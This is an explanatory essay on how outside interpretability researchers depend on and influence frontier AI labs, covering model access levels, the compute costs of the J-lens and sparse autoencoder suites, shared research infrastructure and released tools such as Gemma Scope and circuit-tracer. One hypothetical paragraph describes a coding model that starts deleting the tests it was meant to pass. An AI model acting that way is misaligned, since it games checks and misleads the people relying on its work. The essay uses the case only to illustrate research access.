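The best-documented outside influence in these two episodes came from reviewers who ran no experiments. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June 2026. They write that Anthropic's report was still evolving, "partly in response to our queries". Their first draft had objected that workspace entry in the brain is all-or-nothing, and that the J-space seemed to hold too many concepts at once, about 25. Anthropic's later analyses addressed both points. They found that, given ambiguous evidence, the early layers represented both possibilities but the J-space soon settled on one, and that the 25 or so concepts formed only about six coherent ideas. The exchange changed the paper and prompted new experiments, but it came before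 publication and there is no sign that it altered the team's wider programme.

For attribution graphs, the evidence is weaker still. Anthropic's researchers co-signed the August account, including its warnings about geometry and its open questions, so they clearly took the problems seriously. But they had helped find those problems, and the account does not credit any particular outside result with changing Anthropic's plans. The earlier work on sparse autoencoders is a better candidate. Outsiders' results on deeper models reassured Anthropic's team that its own findings might carry over, which encouraged the company to pursue a plan it already had.

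The J-lens replications are only months old, so a lab that changed its work because of one might not have published anything about it yet. Viswanath's result is a reasonable one to watch, because Anthropic can test it directly on Claude and would have a practical reason to respond if it held there.

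## Unequal access to compute, models and training data

Outside researchers tested the J-lens on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2 because they could not examine Claude's activations. How much this lack of access matters depends on the research question. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions researchers can safely draw from each kind of access.

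### What each level of access allows

A researcher who sees only a model's text output can show that a behaviour is possible. For example, one conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice proves that it can. Broader claims are harder to support, partly because companies change their models and don't always announce it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. The versions of GPT-3.5 in that test are no longer available for checking the result. Commercial chatbots also combine a model with hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search, so when a chatbot refuses a question, an outsider can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

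Output probabilities allow finer comparisons than generated text alone. Suppose Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word. It may never write either word, but probabilities of 1% and 0.01% would still show the difference. Some companies supply probabilities for the words their model wrote. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that provides them for words the researcher chooses.

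Open weights let researchers use lenses, autoencoders, patching and steering to study what a model does now, but the weights alone don't show how it learned to do it. If a researcher finds a feature that represents Texas and wants to know when it formed, she needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. To find out which documents produced the feature, she needs the training data. She may also want repeat training runs from different random starts, to see whether the feature appeared in one run by chance.

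| Access | A question it can answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Can the system do this at all? | ChatGPT in a browser |
| Output probabilities too | Which of two wordings does the model find likelier? | The original GPT-3 |
| Open weights | Which internal steps led to this answer? | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | When and from what did those steps arise? | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM |

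Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are never sufficient for research on internal mechanisms and that open-weight models are only sometimes sufficient. One of the researchers works at EleutherAI, which made Pythia and so has an interest in full openness. But the conclusion about closed models hardly depends on their authority, because nobody can patch activations they can't access.

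Staff at a frontier lab have access to their own models and training data, and the compute to study them. They can also train new versions for a particular study. Anthropic, for example, trained a model to score well with automated judges and then examined it with the J-lens.

### A cheap lens and an expensive dictionary

Open weights are not much use to someone who can't afford the experiment, and the costs of interpretability methods differ enormously. In the expert commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda estimates that the J-lens works well with 10 prompts of 128 tokens. Each prompt needs one backward pass, a calculation of how the output would respond to small changes inside the model, for every number in the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has 3,584 numbers in its stream, so the lens needs 35,840 passes. Together they cover about 4.6 million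 tokens. A backward pass takes roughly four operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$4 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. One graphics processor that manages $10^{14}$ useful operations a second would finish in about half an hour. The same passes serve every layer, so this is the cost for the whole model. Nanda thinks the method is affordable even on frontier models.

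Training a full suite of sparse autoencoders takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them on its Gemma 2 models. The training used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Gemma 2 9B took $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the suite took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$, and the processor that fits a J-lens in half an hour would need about 20 years to do that much computation.

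The suite covers three sizes of model and dictionaries of many widths, so the comparison overstates how much compute is needed to use autoencoders at all. Cunningham's team trained each of its autoencoders, on small models, in less than an hour. But tracing a computation through a whole model requires autoencoders at every layer, and the compute for that is hard to avoid.

Storage is a separate problem. The Google team saved the activations to disk and trained on them from there. For most of the autoencoders they used 8 billion tokens, and they recorded the activations at three places in each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At 4 bytes per number, the total is

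$$\underbrace{8 \times 10^{9}}_{\text{tokens}} \times \underbrace{42}_{\text{layers}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{places}} \times \underbrace{3{,}584}_{\text{width}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{bytes}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{16}\ \text{bytes}$$

That would fill more than 700 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Including the other models and some spare data, the team stored about 20 pebibytes ($2.3 \times 10^{16}$ bytes). They also had to read the data quickly, because a single autoencoder on the 9B model needs more than a gibibyte per second to keep its processors busy.

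An outsider can avoid storing activations on disk by generating them during training and then discarding them. This works best for someone who already knows the right settings, because every new attempt means running the language model again. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once. A group with little money therefore pays more for each mistake. The Google team writes that such costs limit research outside industry, and notes that studies of modern models had mostly kept to a single layer.

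Methods that connect layers need even more compute and memory. A cross-layer transcoder has separate output weights for each pair of layers it connects, counting each layer with itself. That makes 210 sets for a model with 20 layers and 820 for one with 40, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote code that skips inactive features, so computation grows roughly in line with depth, but the parameters still take up memory. These demands limited the work even at Google, where the team trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of their five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

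### Why catching up in ability does not give access

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up, in which an open model matches an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the comparison. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the gap is six months.

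Other measures show a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber skills, from October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public tests.

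Interpretability researchers rarely use the best open models. NDIF, a public research service, surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% performance gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models people usually analysed and frontier systems. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 and the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, but Gemma 2 9B scores 119.5, below the 126.0 of GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023. So a researcher who picks Gemma 2 because its autoencoders are ready to download is studying a model more than three years behind the frontier.

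Even if the capability gap closed completely, outsiders could not investigate why a particular product did what it did. They could study whether models of a given ability plan ahead or keep intermediate results in a working memory, and expect the answers to be relevant to frontier systems. But suppose a company notices in January that its coding model has begun to delete the tests it was supposed to pass. An equally capable open model comes out in May, but its developers used different data and rewarded different behaviour. It may not delete tests at all, and if it does, the cause may be different. The company can examine the January model, the records of what it did and the versions from before the habit appeared, while outsiders have only what the company chose to publish.

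Versions of a model from before post-training are especially valuable. Post-training is the phase in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to act as an assistant. Anthropic used the J-lens on Claude before and after this phase. In their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and his co-authors highlight that, in passages written by a user, the early version represented facts about the user, while the finished one sometimes represented the assistant's possible reactions. Outsiders can make the same comparison on open models whose developers release both versions, but this won't show them what post-training did to Claude.

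Companies have commercial reasons to keep this material private, and some of their safety concerns are reasonable too. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which introduces software that opens models to researchers, warns that the same transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

### Shared machines and fully open models

The most direct attempt to widen access is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It runs large open models on a supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois and now offers researchers free remote access to them. One of these models is Llama 3.1 405B. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 810 gigabytes. Holding them in memory requires eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, which few doctoral students have.

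*NNsight and NDIF* explains that a researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, for example to change the activations at layer 40 and record what happens at layer 60. The NNsight software turns this into a list of operations and sends it to the service, which runs them inside a model that is already loaded and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of the model, so nobody pays for eleven processors that sit idle between experiments. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* stresses that users can modify the model's internal calculations as well as look at them. The service is better suited to lenses, patching and steering than to training an autoencoder on billions of tokens. Europe has a counterpart called eDIF.

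Researchers' access to public computing has also become more secure. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and data, began in January 2024 as a temporary programme due to end in January 2026. Government Executive (2026) reported in September that the NSF was making it permanent and had opened an operations centre to run it. NDIF uses NAIRR resources, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. OpenMined's *Two Years In* lists similar programmes in Britain, the European Union, India and Japan. It also says that poorly resourced institutions make up only a fraction of NAIRR's users, so the programme may mostly be helping universities that were already fairly well resourced.

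None of this gives researchers access to the internals of closed models, although the technology could. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to probe and alter a model without holding its weights. A frontier lab could run the same interface on its own servers, approve each user and limit what data they can export. That would carry some risk, since enough recorded activations might reveal a good deal about the model. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider supplies its internal states.

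The labs' best-known schemes for outsiders, such as the Anthropic Fellows programme, offer money and supervision rather than access to the internals of the labs' own models. Even the Fellows' work on persona vectors and circuit-tracing software relied on open models. OpenAI is a private partner of NAIRR, a computing programme, but that does not amount to giving researchers access to the internals of GPT-5.5.

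Fully open models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with their training data, code and checkpoints, so outsiders can study how abilities form in a way that is impossible even with Llama. No frontier lab releases anything comparable for its flagship model. Fully open models allow the most complete experiments, but they aren't the most capable. The largest Pythia, for example, has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Researchers therefore have to choose between a stronger model and one whose training history they know. For basic questions about how features form, the weaker model may be the better choice.

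### Research agents

Until recently, unaffiliated researchers were short of collaborators as well as computing power. Commercial coding agents, which write and run programs on instruction, now do some of the work that collaborators would do. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon used Anthropic's Claude Code and a tool from Goodfire to build an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code.

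The researchers tested the agent on 30 projects. Ten were replications by AI agents, ten were AI agents' attempts at open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories by human researchers. Human experts checked the same projects, taking 2.2 hours each on average, and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others that the experts had missed. Its judgements agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% when it could not run the code or could read only the report.

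Over 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility. This sounds damning for the field, but the method counts failures generously. The team ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If a single run raises a false alarm 20% of the time, three independent runs will raise at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

AI agents also produced two-thirds of the projects, and the three human judges were authors of the paper. The experiment is better evidence that outsiders can now buy competent checking than that most human research is irreproducible.

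An outside researcher can use an API, a paid connection to a company's models, to get text, sometimes a few probabilities, and agents that can do a great deal of programming. She can have an agent study the activations of an open-weight model such as Qwen, but she can't buy access to Claude's. Lab researchers can use similar agents to study the internals of their own frontier models. Their agents may be better too, since, as Epoch AI points out, leading labs don't always release their most capable models. An outsider also depends on a company that may retire the agent she used, and then nobody can repeat her procedure exactly.

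AI agents could narrow the labour gap between independent researchers and the labs while making the gap in computing power matter more. A volunteer who once spent a month programming one experiment might now have ten ready in a week but no processors to run them on. Outsiders reach this limit immediately with autoencoder suites, but are far from it with methods that need little compute, such as the J-lens.

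### Does scarcity make outsiders follow?

Outside researchers may follow the labs because they lack the resources to do anything else. The evidence that scarcity restricts them is strong. They mostly study weak models, they rely on labs for the largest sets of autoencoders, and they learn about misbehaviour inside production models when a company decides to describe it. These constraints also affect what they work on. Once Google has paid for autoencoders on Gemma, a student with a small budget has a good reason to study Gemma with them, even if she would have preferred to study something else.

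On the other reading, scarcity pushes outsiders towards methods that need little compute, which labs then adopt. The logit lens and Turner's steering method both take very little compute to run, and Anthropic later used methods derived from both on Claude. The two Gemma Scope papers from Google give this some indirect support. Both name steering vectors and probes as the low-compute alternatives to autoencoders, and outsiders had a large part in developing each.

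It is much less clear that scarcity caused these inventions. If four-fifths of interpretability researchers worked outside the labs, they would produce about four-fifths of the low-compute methods even if tight budgets had no effect on creativity. To show an effect, someone would have to find that outsiders produced a larger share of low-compute methods than of methods in general, and nobody seems to have counted. The J-lens also fits this explanation poorly, because it is one of the recent methods that need the least compute, and it came from a company that could afford almost any experiment.

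The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that limited access hinders outside researchers more as a method ages. In 2023, outsiders could contribute as equals because small models were enough to test the idea. A year later, the interesting question was whether it worked on Claude, which only Anthropic could test. If that pattern holds, limited access would do little to stop outsiders from publishing an idea first, but it would often leave the most persuasive demonstration to a lab.

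NDIF may help show which of the two readings is right. If outsiders used small models mainly because they lacked computing power, the models in their papers should get larger now that a 405-billion-parameter model is free to use. The 40% gap in the survey gives a baseline for measuring that change. If outsiders keep using GPT-2 and Gemma, convenience, habit or the supply of ready-made autoencoders probably matters more than the price of processors.

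## Released tools and who uses them

If ready-made autoencoders keep outsiders working on Gemma, the labs may influence the field through their software as well as their papers. The influence of software is easier to study than that of ideas because software has a release date, so researchers can compare what outsiders studied before and after it. The comparison isn't a real experiment, because the labs choose what to release and when.

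### Google's two suites

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". They trained autoencoders at every layer of the 2B and 9B models, on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The suite has about 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million features in total, though many of the features are probably duplicates. Most of the autoencoders come in several versions that use fewer or more features at a time. The release contains over 2,000 files, which anyone may reuse if they give credit.

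These autoencoders replace the ReLU function with one called JumpReLU, which returns zero up to a threshold $\theta$ and leaves larger values unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example with two neurons, a bias of −1.2 removed feature $A$'s false reading of 1.2 but also cut its correct reading from 2 to 0.8. A threshold of 1.5 removes the false reading and leaves the correct one at 2.

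Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. McDougall and colleagues believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: all layers of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3: all layers of 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | Every model |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |
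| Tools that span layers | None | Four-layer dictionaries for every size; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
| Activations stored | About 23 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |

The new transcoders come with an optional shortcut from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec} + W_{skip}x$$

Part of what an MLP does is linear, and the $W_{skip}x$ term can handle that part without using any features. If a layer doubles its input and also adds 3 whenever the input passes 5, the skip term does the doubling and one feature is enough to add the 3.

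McDougall's team wants outsiders to use the second suite to audit AI agents and to study failures such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that basic research on autoencoders was no longer a priority for the team by the time the suite came out, but the team still hoped others would find the tools useful.

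Both technical papers end with a list of open problems. Neel Nanda wrote the first list, which has 25 questions. The second has 22. It drops the questions about improving autoencoders and adds others about hidden goals, unfaithful reasoning and the traces that fine-tuning leaves. McDougall and colleagues explain that they are "less excited" about new autoencoder designs. Readers can use the lists to check whether later papers addressed questions that Google had suggested.

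### How much use the suites get

Download and citation counts are poor measures of how much Gemma Scope 2 is used. Its landing page on Hugging Face shows no download count, and McDougall and colleagues keep the files in separate repositories. A download count would be a poor guide anyway, because one person's script can fetch the same file a hundred times while a university group shares a single copy. Citation counts combine people who used the autoencoders with people who only mention them.

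Google's evidence that the first suite succeeded is a short list of examples in its announcement of the second, which credits the first with enabling research on hallucination, on secret information that a model has learned but does not output, and on training safer models. Google presumably chose these from a longer list. Three good papers in 17 months would otherwise be a modest result for so much computation.

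The release dates are also only a rough guide to when outsiders could use the tools. Outside testers such as Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso had used Gemma Scope before July 2024. Neuronpedia was still adding pages and labels for Gemma Scope 2 in late January 2026, so some people could not easily browse its features until weeks after the launch.

### Five papers from 2026

Reading the papers that use the suites is more informative than counting them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 and examines what fine-tuning does to a model's internals, a question on both of Google's lists. The paper may have been an outsider's response to Google's suggestion, or it might have been written without either list, since Google's lists cite a 2024 academic study of the same question.

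*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026) tries to describe features from the model's weights. It scores the coherence of each feature's meaning by spelling similarity, vector similarity and entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the three scores agreed only moderately. They also varied smoothly, with no natural line between meaningful and meaningless features, so the researchers had to set a cut-off by rank. Google had asked for computable measures of interpretability in its 2024 list but not in its 2025 list. The researchers were therefore working on a question that Google had just dropped, and they used the older of the two suites.

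*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the automatic descriptions of features still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. The researchers worked mainly on Gemma 3 27B, and they say they used standard released models, autoencoders and labels because they wanted to audit the tools "practitioners actually use". They repeated the main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders from a different source, and found much the same structure.

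*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks for unstable features, which are active on a base prompt but switch off on a composed one. It compares the interpretability of these lost features with that of surviving and randomly chosen features. If a feature reliably stood for a concept, it should stay on while the concept is in the text, so features that disappear would be evidence against reading an autoencoder's output as a list of the concepts present. Even this kind of criticism can follow a lab's suggestion. Both of Google's lists have a section on "red-teaming", or trying to break, sparse autoencoders, and both include the question of how robust claims about their interpretability are.

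Only the fifth paper is clearly outside both lists. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), by a single author, examines whether a model distinguishes statements that happen to be false from those that could not be true. "It snowed in Cairo yesterday" is probably false, but "this triangle has four sides" is impossible. The author looked for features in Gemma 3 4B that responded most to one class of sentence and fired on at least 5% of its examples. This part was exploratory, and the author reports no significance tests for it because the author chose the features using the same sentences used to measure them. The paper also analyses the raw activations, which needs no autoencoder.

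This author chose an autoencoder from layer 12 with the narrowest dictionary on offer and few features active at a time. McDougall and colleagues recommend wider dictionaries with more active features for most work, but the sample code on their page for the same model loads exactly the combination that the author used. This could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the author took the autoencoder's settings from a lab's example, even though the research question was entirely original.

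Five papers cannot show how often outsiders follow Google's lists of questions. Every paper in such a sample involves Gemma, because people find them by searching for Gemma Scope. The lists are also so broad that matches are easy to find. If the lists covered half of what researchers might want to do with an autoencoder, about half of all papers would match even if no researcher had read the lists.

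### Anthropic's releases

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software on 29 May 2025. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier software covered separate steps, such as training the dictionaries or drawing the features, and that the pieces did not always work together. The new library finds the graph, displays it and lets the user test it by changing features. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software, partly because it leaves much of each transcoder on disk until needed.

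People can make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia without special hardware. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported almost 5,000 graphs two weeks after launch and a record 100,000 automated requests to the site in one day. The request count covers all of Neuronpedia's services, and a few heavy users could account for most of it.

At first the site could draw new graphs only for Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders from Gemma Scope. Someone who wanted a graph of a Llama or Qwen model had to compute it elsewhere and upload it. People using Anthropic's method on the site therefore had to study a Google model, since Google had already released the necessary transcoders. In August the site added Qwen3-4B with transcoders from the Anthropic Fellows, though only for prompts of up to 64 tokens (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).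 According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), by January 2026 the library worked with any model in Transformers, a widely used collection. Users still need transcoders for their chosen model, and those remain expensive to train.

Anthropic also suggested what to study by publishing, with the software, graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed, offering them "as inspiration". Outsiders then improved the release. Neuronpedia's automatic labels had often described the word that activated a feature and missed the word that the feature predicted. One feature was active just before the digit 8, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, following the old procedure, labelled it "citation numbers". Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, wrote a procedure that also considers the next word, and it produced the label "say 8". Labels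 from the new procedure became the default in the later layers of the Gemma graphs.

Anthropic's J-lens code, released in July 2026, lets anyone apply the method to another model in minutes or hours. Google's Gemma Scope, by contrast, is a set of finished dictionaries that work only on the models Google trained them for. The J-lens release may have drawn outsiders to Anthropic's method, but they soon used it on models from several developers. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a modified "J++ Lens" on 15 October.

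### Outside tools that the labs use

Software has also moved from outsiders to the labs. TransformerLens lets a researcher record or change the activations inside a model. Hanna and colleagues credit it to Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom (2022). They made it the default backend of *circuit-tracer*, so anyone who uses that tool to run Anthropic's method with the default settings also runs TransformerLens.

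SAELens, a library for training and using sparse autoencoders, began as Bloom's project. It now belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and David Chanin leads its development. Google instructs Gemma Scope 2 users to install SAELens and load the autoencoders through it. The library also includes Anthropic's version of JumpReLU, so it supports tools from rival companies.

Neuronpedia has the best-documented history of the three. Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it started as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Lin turned explaining neurons into an online game. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to concentrate on serving researchers.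 He did so under the direction of Bloom, who also had a part in the other two tools.

Charitable money paid for Neuronpedia's early work. The first donors were the team at Manifund, a funding platform, according to Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia also announced a year's funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a charity that supports AI safety projects, and its other supporters include Open Philanthropy. Ashgro, a separate organisation, is the site's fiscal sponsor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). The site began outside the labs but has never been entirely separate from them, since OpenAI supplied its first data and Anthropic now helps to support it.

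In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made seven, and Anthropic Fellows made another three. Most of the other 25 came from universities, start-ups, other companies and individuals, some of whom had mentors at the labs. But the site features nine releases at the top, where visitors see them first, and lab staff or Fellows made seven of those.

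Google also used an outside training method in Gemma Scope 2. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and two co-authors proposed end-to-end training in 2024, in a project from Apollo Research, and Adam Karvonen later showed that a short final stage of it was enough. Ordinary training rewards an autoencoder for copying activations, whether or not the copied details matter to the model. The end-to-end stage also penalises changes in the model's predictions:

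$$L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how far the predictions move when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. $\alpha$ scales the KL term to match MSE, and the researcher chooses $\beta$, the weight on the KL term. If MSE is 4 and KL is 0.02, an $\alpha$ of 200 scales the KL term to 4, and a $\beta$ of 1 weights the two terms equally. Google applied this stage to a few of its dictionaries and credited both papers.

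The labs use software written by outside researchers and acknowledge it publicly. The software probably made less difference than its use suggests, since Google could easily have written its own loading code and Anthropic already had an interface for its graphs. The outside tools saved the labs engineering time and gave them an audience, but there is no sign that they changed what either company chose to research. Anthropic also influenced Neuronpedia, which checks uploaded graphs against a format that Lin derived from Anthropic's files. Goodfire and EleutherAI contributed graphs to the site.

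### Do releases steer outsiders?

A release could steer outsiders by making one choice much easier than the rest. In June 2025, someone with no programming skills who wanted a graph got one of Gemma-2-2B. Teaching can have the same effect. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, planned to replace the first Gemma Scope with the second in its exercises, so its students will learn the subject on Gemma 3 and may keep using it. Such choices reinforce themselves, as in the label study, whose researchers picked the standard tools because other people used them.

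A release can also influence which parts of a model researchers study. For Gemma Scope 2, Google offers the widest choice of dictionaries at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports its interpretability scores at approximately the same four depths for Gemma, GPT-2, Mistral and Llama. The 65% depth has no special significance in the last three models, so the researchers probably took the figure from Google's suite.

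The opposing argument is that a free tool gives people more choice. Without Gemma Scope 2, the research for the impossibility paper would have required training a dictionary first or doing without one. Critics gain too, because they can test the same autoencoders that others rely on. Outsiders have also gone beyond the models that labs prepared for them. Andy Arditi trained autoencoders for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Chanin did so for Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Users, too, wanted more than the labs supplied. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, with an autoencoder from Goodfire, "by popular demand", according to its post *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

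Both arguments can be right. The evidence that releases steer outside research is mostly about which models, layers and settings researchers use, while the evidence that researchers remain free is mostly about which questions they ask. This gives some support to the view that releases determine the materials of outside research more than its topics. However, the choice of materials can also limit the topics. Questions about how a model learned something need checkpoints, which neither Gemma suite provides, so a researcher who settles on Gemma for its autoencoders also gives up some questions.

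### What a proper test would compare

The second suite is better than the first for testing whether releasing a suite leads to more interpretability research on its model. Gemma Scope came out soon after Gemma 2, so any rise in studies of Gemma 2 could be due to interest in a new model. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, nine months before its suite. Someone could count the interpretability papers on Gemma 3 before and after December 2025, and compare the change with the change in Gemma 3's use in other language model research, where autoencoders don't help.

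Suppose that Gemma 3's share of interpretability papers rose from 10% to 25%, and that its share of other papers rose from 10% to 14%. The estimated effect of the release would be

$$(25 - 10) - (14 - 10) = 11 \text{ percentage points}$$

The subtraction removes the part of the rise due to Gemma 3's general popularity. It would not remove the effect of several other interpretability releases in the same months, including the change that allowed *circuit-tracer* to run on Gemma 3.

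The influence on questions is harder to test. Judges could read paper summaries with the model names removed and mark which ones match a question on Google's 2025 list. If papers on Gemma matched more often than papers on Qwen, and the gap had widened since the list came out, the list probably had some influence. The judges would also need a decoy list of equally broad questions from another source to measure how many matches occur by chance.

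Neither of Google's technical papers makes this kind of comparison. The second says its authors were encouraged by the quality of the research that the first release had enabled, but that judgement doesn't address what outsiders would have done without that release.

A smaller test would avoid the problem of finding a comparable model. Google trained autoencoders on only layers 10, 22 and 34 of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers. Researchers who use probes or steering vectors on this model don't need autoencoders and can pick any layer. If they chose those three much more often than neighboring layers, Google's release would be the most likely reason.

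## Research programmes and problem lists written outside the labs

Neel Nanda wrote Google's 2024 list of questions for users of Gemma Scope, but he had published a much longer list before he worked there. Outsiders can influence a field by writing problem lists, since this takes no computing power or access to Claude.

### Two lists of open problems

In December 2022 Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of projects for people new to the subject. He had recently left Anthropic and was working independently, and he joined Google DeepMind the following year. He sorted the problems under nine headings, including superposition, training dynamics and image models, and graded them by difficulty. He thought a beginner with some preparation could do the easiest in a few days to two weeks, while harder ones could fill a two- or three-month internship.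 One problem was to find out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers, and whether its method resembles the one small networks use for clock arithmetic.

Many of the problems on Nanda's list extended work by labs. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that a network gives its most important features dimensions of their own, and Nanda suggested checking whether GPT-2 does this for a word's position in the text. Other problems built on Anthropic's papers on small transformers or OpenAI's public collection of neurons in image models. The rest drew on his own research and that of other groups. Nanda was unaffiliated when he wrote the list, but he had just left a lab and knew its questions well.

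It is hard to find out who solved which problems. Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet where people could leave contact details and look up existing work on each problem, but nobody seems to have published a count of the results. Even a complete spreadsheet would partly record people's plans. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems, partly because it doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders. The list did have a heading for superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders address, so he had identified an important problem but not the method that most people would soon use on it.

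The other list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is a review of the field by 29 authors for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The nonprofit Apollo Research combined their views and warned that the result might not match the opinions of any one of them. Six of the 29 were at Apollo, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Most of the others worked at universities, nonprofits and start-ups.

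Nanda had offered ready-made projects, but Sharkey and colleagues based their review on the weaknesses of existing methods. They divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The first step is already difficult because single neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers. The obvious parts of a network are therefore not the right ones to study, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders and similar methods lack a solid theory of what the right parts would be.

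One group took up that problem, but the review did not prompt it. According to Sharkey's list of posts, Apollo announced parameter decomposition, a new way of splitting networks, on 25 January 2025, four days before the review appeared. Three of the method's five inventors (Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Lee Sharkey) also co-wrote the review, so they had described a gap they were already trying to fill. Experts naturally do this, but it means a match between a list and later research doesn't show that the list caused the research.

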